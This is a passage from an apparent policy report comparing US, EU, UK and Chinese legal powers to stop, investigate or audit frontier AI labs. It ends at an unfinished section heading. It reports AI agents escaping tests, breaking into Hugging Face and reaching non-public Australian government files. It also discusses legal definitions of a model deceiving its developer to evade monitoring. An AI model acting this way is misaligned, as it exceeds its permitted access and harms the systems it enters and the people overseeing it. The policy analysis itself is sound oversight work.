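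Judicial review is harder to get than under most federal laws because the 2018 Act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing an agency. A challenger generally has to argue that the department exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, argued on 23 June that Commerce had exceeded its authority. A week later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a licence, as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The government could therefore argue that the court had nothing left to decide, and a doubtful power can last a long time if officials withdraw each order before a judge rules on it.

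BIS can act within days of learning about a risk because it needs no formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments before it sends a letter. Kessler said that another part of Commerce assesses such risks, and pointed to CAISI. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that officials can suspend a company's main product under criteria the public has never seen. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) also complains that the government has only blunt tools and no proportionate remedy for a smaller problem.

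Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control in its holding category for new technologies, with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. This would take longer to write, but a lab would know in advance whether its next model needs a licence. Kessler seems content with the uncertainty. He told the committee that more regulation does not mean more national security, and that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they bypass the voluntary testing framework.

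### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could get military supplies ahead of civilian buyers. Most of its powers expire unless they are periodically renewed. Under Title I, the president can require a company to perform contracts that he considers necessary for national defence before its other work. Officials do this by placing a "rated" order, which the company must generally accept and fulfil first. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. He can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without significant disruption.

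A rated order could oblige Alder to give the Pentagon computing time on its model before serving commercial customers. Such orders are poorly suited to making Alder stop something, though officials could in theory place so many, or allocate so much of Alder's computing capacity to defence work, that it had none left for a training run. A court would probably ask whether the government needed the capacity.

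The law is harder to apply when the government orders something a lab does not want to make. In February 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop limits on military use of its models. The regulations let a supplier reject an order for an item or service it does not provide. Anthropic could have argued that a version of Claude without those limits was a product it didn't sell, and the Pentagon could have answered that it was the same product on different terms. No court had to decide the question, because the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk instead.

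The government can get some of the same results through contracts. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed on 5 June, directs security agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their products. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, describe its main demand as a ban on "kill switches", under which a company may not disable, degrade or materially change a system in government use without the government's knowledge and approval. This condition could make AI less safe, because a lab that discovers a dangerous fault in a model may want to switch it off everywhere at once but would first need the government's approval.

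Section 705 of the Act lets the government demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony as needed to administer the Act, including for surveys of the industries that defence relies on. The government can use this power without placing a priority order. In October 2023 President Biden directed Commerce to use it to make companies training very large models, those that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, report on their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had begun to collect these reports.

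This is the clearest federal use of a binding power on training itself, but it only required labs to describe what they were doing. Commerce proposed a permanent rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never completed it because Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. Critics argued that Congress meant section 705 for studying defence suppliers, and that using it to continuously supervise a largely civilian industry stretched it too far. The objection has some merit, but a survey aimed at a specific defence concern, such as the theft of weights by a foreign state, would be easier to justify.

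A person who wilfully disobeys a priority order or refuses to answer a survey faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A large lab could easily afford the fine, but the possible prison sentence may concern its executives more. The government can also ask a federal court to order compliance, where the lab can argue that the demand falls outside the Act.

### Emergency economic powers

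The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) gives the president wide control over dealings with foreigners. He must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. He can then block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control uses the Act to run most American sanctions, which already bar labs and banks from serving certain customers.

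No president has used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to hold back a lab's model. Using it would avoid the argument over whether answering a prompt counts as an export. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, but it considers this route legally weaker than export control. An amendment to IEEPA protects "informational materials" such as books and films from being blocked, and Legion LegalTech has argued that a model and its answers qualify. An existing emergency order on information technology seems a poor fit, because it was meant to keep foreign adversaries' products out of American networks, and officials worried about Fable wanted to stop an American product from going abroad.

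The need for a foreign interest also limits what the president could do about training. When an American lab trains a model in Texas on its own computers, there may be no foreign party to the transaction. The closest attempt came in January 2024, when Commerce proposed using emergency powers to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who were training powerful models. Officials would have learned about training by foreign developers, but the rule would not have applied to OpenAI's or Anthropic's training of their own models.

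The criminal penalties match those for export violations, with up to 20 years in prison for a wilful breach. Congress can end an emergency, but needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers if the president vetoes the resolution. Courts have usually deferred to presidents on whether an emergency exists, but they defer less on what the Act permits. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the Act did not authorise tariffs. A lab challenging an emergency order would cite that case to argue that Congress must clearly authorise a major new power before a president can claim it.

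### Consumer-protection law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC can demand documents, hold an administrative hearing and order a company to stop the practice. The company can then ask a federal appeals court to overturn the order. If it breaks a final order, it can owe more than $50,000 per violation.

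The FTC has demanded information from labs several times. In 2023 it sent OpenAI a long demand covering possible harm to consumers and how the company trained and tested its models. In 2021 it also required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete finished facial-recognition models built with customers' photos, after alleging that the company had misled those customers. But this was a remedy for past misconduct, and the commission had to show deception first. It could not have required Everalbum to get approval before training the models.

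The more a lab promises, the more exposed it is to a deception claim. If Alder publishes a policy of testing every model for hacking ability before release and then skips a test, the FTC can treat the policy as a misleading statement. If Alder has promised nothing, the FTC has to prove unfairness, which requires showing injury to consumers. An attack on another company's servers may not clearly count as consumer injury. The law could therefore discourage labs from publishing the detailed commitments that make them easier to supervise.

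State attorneys general enforce similar laws. California's suit against OpenAI is the furthest anyone has taken this approach with a lab. If the court grants an injunction on the nuisance claim, a state judge will have limited how a frontier lab trains its models before any federal agency has.

### The EU's AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power, exercised through its AI Office, to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models. The Act applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It imposes extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Providers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

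The European Commission usually begins by requesting information. According to its *Article 91* page, it can ask for the documents that a provider must keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. Before the request is sent, the AI Office may choose to hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the company.

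If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The European Commission's *Article 92* page shows that the Office must consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, and may appoint outside experts. The Office can ask for access through an API (a connection that lets one program use another) or other technical means, including source code. The law firm CMS noted that the draft rules for these evaluations also covered the model's weights and the computers that host it.

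The final rules, in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, took effect on 10 August. The regulation's opening recitals, on EUR-Lex, require the Commission to specify the technical means and conditions of access, which gives a lab some protection against an open-ended demand. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* lists the regulation's other subjects, including the selection of experts, the protection of confidential information and a company's right to see the file against it.

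The Commission can then request changes. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it can require a provider to comply with the ordinary duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU. It can also require measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". Finally, it can have the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The text requires an evaluation for the milder step of reducing a risk but not for withdrawal, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would still have to respect the EU principle of proportionality, so a court might overturn a withdrawal ordered without an evaluation.

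If a lab offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission may make them binding and close the matter without a formal measure. This could suit both sides when they agree about the risk but not about the legal duty, because the lab avoids a finding against it and the Commission gets commitments it can enforce.

Fines are available at each stage. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to find that the company intentionally or negligently broke the Act, failed to answer an information request or answered it misleadingly, refused access for an evaluation, or ignored a requested measure. For a company with €20 billion in turnover:

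- 3% of €20 billion is €600 million.
- €600 million is more than €15 million, so the maximum is €600 million.

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A small developer with a turnover of €100 million could be fined €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, so the Act's maximum fine is a much larger share of turnover for a small company than for a large one. When setting a fine, however, the Commission must consider proportionality, the gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the company has made.

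Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so an appeal carries some risk. A lab can also ask the courts to annul other binding decisions. Suing does not automatically suspend a decision, so a lab that wants to keep its model on sale in the meantime must persuade a judge to grant interim relief.

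### The first use of the EU powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One group of requests concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company's lawyers because, for some AI systems, a company may lawfully leave a "simple" request unanswered. Article 91 makes no such exception for general-purpose models, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply.

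The Commission became more forceful as it learned about the summer's accidents. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned recall in connection with specific incidents. In October the Commission confirmed that it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

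On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had submitted incident reports but her staff still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She thought companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. In those cases, a larger fine for incomplete answers would not get the Commission the missing information.

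KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA* dated the companies' replies to 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson for the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet gone beyond gathering information, though several newspapers had called its October questions an investigation. It had not announced any evaluations, required measures or fines.

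A formal case would have to deal with the fact that the accidents happened during testing. Euronews asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a test in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reported that lawyers dispute its reach. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act also exempts pre-market research, testing and development, but not testing in real-world conditions.

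Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This policy is sensible but difficult to support from the text. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face when its agents broke in.

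The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to deal with risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources suggested a similar case, in which the incidents would count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The argument is strongest for a model already on the EU market, because its provider clearly has duties under the Act. One of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so OpenAI could accept the Commission's reasoning for the released model and reject it for the unreleased one.

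### Britain and China

Britain has no statute for frontier models, although the government said in July 2024 that it would set requirements for companies developing the most powerful ones. The AI Security Institute tests models only because labs agree to it. Ministers who wanted to stop a lab would have to use a power from another field of law, as their American counterparts do.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets British ministers review and block deals that give someone control over a sensitive company or asset, including valuable technical information. In 2022 they used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They might also use it if a British lab tried to license a model's weights to a buyer they distrusted. They could not use it to stop the lab from training the model or selling ordinary subscriptions. A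 company can challenge an order through judicial review, but if it breaks the order it faces a penalty of up to 5% of worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher.

The Online Safety Act 2023 deals with illegal and harmful content on certain online services. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into the social network X in January 2026 after users made sexualised images of real people with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Ofcom can impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. The Act gives it strong power over what a released product does to users, but none over a hacking test inside a lab.

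China controls entry to the market more directly. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the Chinese public must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees the system and had listed 302 services by the end of 2024. It can warn a company, order corrections or have a service suspended. The company can seek administrative review or go to court, but may be reluctant to if it needs approval for its next product.

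The assessment deals mainly with content. Under technical guidance issued in 2024, a company should draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and its model should give acceptable answers to 90% of them. The company should also reject a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful. Chinese law thus regulates one part of training, the choice of data, as a condition of release. The 2023 rules do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese lab could therefore use a dangerous model in its own research without going through this process, although other laws on data and network security would still apply.

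### Release and training compared

The table shows which decisions each power could change. "Reports only" means that officials can demand information about a decision but cannot reverse it.

| Power | Training | Internal use | Release | Choice of customers | Use on a lab by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Only through foreign staff's access | Foreign staff's access | Yes for weights sent abroad; disputed for remote use | Foreign customers | Anthropic, June 2026 |
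| US priority orders | Indirectly, by taking capacity | Indirectly, by taking capacity | No clear power to stop it | Can put the government first | Threatened against Anthropic |
| US information surveys | Reports only | Reports only | Reports only | Reports only | Yes, from 2024 until the order's revocation |
| US emergency economic powers | Only with a foreign interest | Only with a foreign interest | Argued for, for foreign users | Yes, through sanctions | Ordinary sanctions only |
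| US consumer-protection law | After deception or consumer injury | After deception or consumer injury | Yes, on the same findings | Rarely | FTC inquiries; California suit pending |
| EU AI Act | Duty to manage risk; reach before release disputed | Disputed before release | Yes, in the EU | Can restrict EU availability | Information requests |
| UK law | No frontier power | No frontier power | Particular harms only | Some sensitive deals | Ofcom investigation of X |
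| Chinese generative AI rules | Data used for public services | Exempt without a public service | Yes, through assessment and filing | Public services only | Routine for public chatbots |

Existing powers reach a model's release more readily than its training. A lab that releases a model usually sells it, often abroad, and trade and consumer laws apply to those sales. A training run may involve nobody outside the company. Suppose Alder plans a large reinforcement learning run in Texas, with American staff, on a model it has no plans to sell. An export letter would have little to restrict. Emergency powers would require a foreign interest, and the FTC would need a deception or an injury to consumers. Officials could demand a report under the Defense Production Act and learn what Alder intended, but they could only ask it to stop.

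The advantage is smaller in Europe if the Commission's supporters read Article 55 correctly. The Act also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for systemic risk, so officials may hear about a large model before its training ends. Alder could still argue that it has no obligations to the Commission for a model it never intends to put on the EU market. That gap matters because a lab can benefit considerably from using such a model in its own research, and because the attack on Hugging Face began in a test.

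## Finding out what is happening inside a lab

Officials can't stop a training run they don't know about, and American labs have no general duty to announce one. Most of what governments know about labs comes from the labs themselves, in documents they publish and notices they send after something goes wrong. Officials can learn more by demanding records, questioning executives or testing a model, and even more if an outside examiner works inside the company. These methods need skilled staff, and in the United States several still depend on the lab's consent.

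### Published reports

Three American states have passed laws that require frontier labs to report on their own safety work. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The Illinois act's main duties begin in stages.

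All three laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Suppose Alder, the invented lab, uses 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model's original training and 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so the laws cover Alder even though neither stage crosses the threshold alone. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

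California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, protects unreleased weights, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of internal use. California asks how the company "approaches" these subjects, while New York wants a detailed account of how it "handles" them. Neither state sets the safety standard itself, so a lab that promises little can easily comply. A lab can also weaken a promise later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

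A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of any outside evaluation. The developer may publish the report on the day of release, which leaves officials no time to act on it beforehand. This is still stricter than earlier practice. In 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available as an experimental model about three weeks before it published a model card, the usual safety summary. Under the state laws, a developer could not delay the report by calling a model experimental unless outsiders were using the model mainly to develop or evaluate it.

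A lab does not have to publish a transparency report for a model that only its own staff use. It can also redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original text for five years. The laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Readers therefore have some reason to trust what a lab publishes, but it may have left out something important.

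### Incident reports

The three states require labs to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

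The threshold for catastrophic risk is very high. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

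This definition leaves out many accidents that officials would want to know about. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. OpenAI probably had to report it under SB 53 only if its agents had deceived the company's monitoring in the way the last category describes. An attorney general could argue that smaller harms count when they arise from a risk that might have become catastrophic, but that reading stretches the text.

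California gives a developer 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York allows 72 hours, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) treats as a marked departure from California's approach. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours from when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Under California's wording, a lab could spend weeks deciding whether an event qualifies and then claim that it discovered the incident only at the end of its review. That argument would be much weaker in the other two states.

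If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. An ordinary report can be short, since the states ask for the date, why the event qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, so officials who want complete information will need to ask for it.

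### Eighty-four days in the Australian portal case

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

Most likely, no state deadline applied. Only one of the three laws, California's, was clearly in force in June. New York's would not take effect until 2027, and Illinois's governor had not yet signed SB 315. The event probably did not qualify as a critical safety incident under California's law, since access to non-public files falls far short of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

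If the event had qualified and all three laws had been in force, the deadlines would have depended on when in August OpenAI learned of it. The table uses the first and last days of the month and assumes in each case that the company knew enough that day to start both types of deadline.

| OpenAI learns of the event | California deadline | New York and Illinois deadline | Wait until 10 September |
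|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August | 16 August | 4 August | 40 days |
| 31 August | 15 September | 3 September | 10 days |

A notice on 10 September would have missed the 72-hour deadline whichever day in August OpenAI learned of the event. It would have met California's deadline if OpenAI had learned of the event on or after 26 August. At least 44 of the 84 days passed before the company knew, and none of these laws would have shortened that part of the delay, because they don't set a time limit for reviewing records of what agents have done. Such a limit would be useful, because a lab with poor monitoring currently gets more time to report an accident than one that notices it at once.

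The reports would also have gone to American state officials. The laws don't require a lab to tell the organisation whose systems its agent entered. California may pass incident reports to its legislature and governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the list doesn't include foreign governments. New York may send them to "other governmental entities", which could include Australia's government.

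Other reporting rules would not have closed the gap. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office, but the five days start when the company learns that its model was involved. Australia's data-breach law requires the organisation that holds the personal information to report a breach and gives it 30 days to assess a suspected one, but an agency can't begin that assessment if nobody has told it about the intrusion.

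### Internal use and whistleblowers

A large developer must send the state summaries of any assessments it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California, the company can set a different reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing, while under the New York State Senate's text the regulator must agree to the change. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records laws.

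The duty to send summaries may be the most useful part of the three laws for officials interested in training and research, since it covers models that the public may never see. But a summary can leave out the evidence behind its conclusions. If Alder starts using a powerful model for AI research the day after it sends a summary, officials may not receive the next one for almost three months. Alder also has to summarize only the assessments it has made. Skipping an assessment could violate the framework Alder wrote, which must explain how it assesses internal use.

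Employees can fill some of these gaps. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not silence or punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. They need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. SB 53 doesn't list journalists or foreign governments among the permitted recipients, so it would not clearly protect an OpenAI employee who contacted the Australian government directly about the portal.

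Large developers in California must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The company must update the person each month on its investigation and share the disclosures each quarter with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents these features as Illinois's improvements on California's law, but California's SB 53 already included them.

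The two states differ more on what happens after retaliation. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, says employees in California can sue, ask for an injunction and recover their legal fees. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. SB 315 forbids retaliation but doesn't include these provisions, and leaves other employee rights to the state's general Whistleblower Act. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so New York employees must rely on the state's general employment law.

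Covered employees can tell officials about a risky plan before the lab carries it out, whereas incident reports come only after something has happened. However, the definition of a covered employee may exclude an engineer with no responsibility for safety who sees something alarming while building a product. That engineer may have some protection under general law but would need to work out which law applies before speaking.

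### Penalties, and whether a state can stop a model

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Filing duty in 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
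| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes, with private lawsuits | No | Yes |
| Company filing | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Power to stop a model over safety | No | No | No |

Only the attorney general can seek these penalties in court, and only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, but the penalty sections don't cover them. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. A public finding that a company hid an incident would probably hurt it more than the penalty.

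The filing rules in New York and Illinois come closest to controlling development. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. Neither law lets officials reject a statement because they think a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus the fees it owes. An attorney general might use another law to seek an injunction against a company that persistently refused, but the company could end the dispute by filing the statement.

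New York nearly adopted a stronger law. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* reported that the RAISE bill, as legislators first passed it, would have barred a company from deploying a model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill also included outside audits and penalties of up to $30 million. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, omits the ban and the audits, but it lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules and consider further reporting requirements. New York could therefore ask for more information without passing another law, though it would need one to block a release.

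A federal reporting rule could partly replace the state systems. All three laws let state officials accept compliance with a federal rule instead, if that rule is at least as strict or substantially equivalent. Illinois also requires the federal rule to include comparable outside audits, and New York requires copies of the federal incident reports. The Super Intelligence Force is considering a federal reporting duty, and a well-designed one could spare labs from filing the same information three times. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so an agency that buys AI services could use the contract's terms to limit what California learns.

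### Information demands

When officials demand information from a lab, as Bonta did in his subpoena to OpenAI, they choose the questions. They can obtain internal messages, test records and drafts that would never appear in a published report. But these demands usually follow an event that has worried someone, and a lab may take weeks or months to search its records.

The Federal Trade Commission has two main ways to get information from a lab. In an investigation of suspected wrongdoing, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can also order companies to answer questions for a general study, without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 the commission sent section 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. Its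 staff published a report in January 2025, almost a year later, which is acceptable for a market study but much too slow to inform a decision about a model due for release within a month.

The FTC's 2026 inquiry into the labs is more closely related to safety, but the commission still has to connect what it finds to its legal powers. For such studies, the FTC often sends section 6(b) orders to nine or fewer companies, because a federal paperwork law generally requires White House approval before an agency sends the same questions to ten or more. Nine orders are enough to cover the leading American labs, but not all of the companies that supply or test them.

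A lab can leave out material protected by legal privilege, and its lawyers may read a question narrowly. If an agency asks Alder for every report of "unauthorised access" by an agent, Alder could omit episodes it had recorded as "unexpected network activity" without inventing or destroying any records. The agency would do better to ask for every case in which an agent contacted a system outside its assigned task, together with the logs. A lab may also not know what its own agents have done, a harder problem that the EU has already encountered with its information requests.

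### Hearings

At a hearing, legislators can make an executive answer in public. Knowingly making a materially false statement to Congress is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even if the witness is not under oath. Regulators and courts can check a clear answer against the lab's records. But members of Congress often have only about five minutes each for questions, and an executive can use up much of that time with a general answer or a promise to reply in writing.

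Hearings are most useful when the questioners already have documents. A committee can then ask Alder's chief executive why the security team did not learn until August about an agent's access on 18 June. That question requires a specific answer, which the committee can check against logs or another witness, whereas asking whether the company takes security seriously will produce little. In 2021, former Facebook employee Frances Haugen gave Congress internal research before she testified, so senators could compare the company's public claims with it.

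The US Senate's inquiries into the labs can produce this kind of record. The Australian hearing was limited because an Australian parliamentary committee can summon people and documents within the country but has no practical way to compel an executive in San Francisco to attend. A company with customers and staff in Australia still has commercial reasons to cooperate, but if it sends only a local policy manager, that witness may never have seen the agent's logs.

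### Outside audits

An auditor can compare a lab's promises with its records. Illinois will be the first of the three states to require this, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. The audit covers the framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and the ban on misleading statements. It doesn't directly cover the section on incident reporting, though the framework must explain how the company responds to incidents.

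The auditor must have relevant expertise and see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not tie payment to the result. The company can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict copying or note-taking. These precautions can protect secrets, but an auditor who can't keep notes will find it harder to defend a critical finding months later.

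The audit report must describe any material departures from the law and assess the company's internal controls. It must also name the people who worked on it, explain the method and disclose conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Illinois General Assembly also gave the state agency and attorney general access to the report, but only with the permitted redactions. Officials enforcing the law may therefore need a subpoena or another investigative power to see passages the company removed.

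An annual audit is better at finding a bad routine than a sudden danger. The auditor should notice if Alder's staff have skipped required tests for months. But if Alder begins a risky training run in February and the auditor arrives in November, the finding will come too late to change the run. The auditor also checks whether Alder followed its framework, which may not show whether the framework was good enough.

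In September 2026 California adopted two laws about the people who do such audits. One of them, SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), lets the state designate auditors with expertise in AI risk as independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for choosing these organisations and procedures for suspending or removing them. The criteria must cover technical skill, independence and conflicts of interest. Designated organisations will report each year on their methods, governance and funding.

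SB 813 expressly does not require any company to hire one of these organisations, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. Labs may still want an approved auditor because an audit done to one of the law's standards is relevant evidence if someone later sues over harm from a model. That evidence isn't conclusive, so a favourable audit doesn't automatically protect a lab from liability.

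The companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more directly. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate auditors, remove them from the registry or refer them to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the requirements.

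An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. This is significantly weaker, because an auditor who hopes to join the company later has a reason to be lenient even if neither side mentions a job until the audit is finished.

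Labs will also have chosen their auditors, and the auditors will have settled on their methods, well before California can remove an incompetent one. Companies agreed under the White House Accord to hire auditors by the end of 2026, and Illinois requires its first audits from 2028, but California's registry may not open until 2029. California's agency could reduce the problem by publishing its criteria early, since it doesn't have to wait for the 2028 and 2029 deadlines.

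### Testing by government institutes

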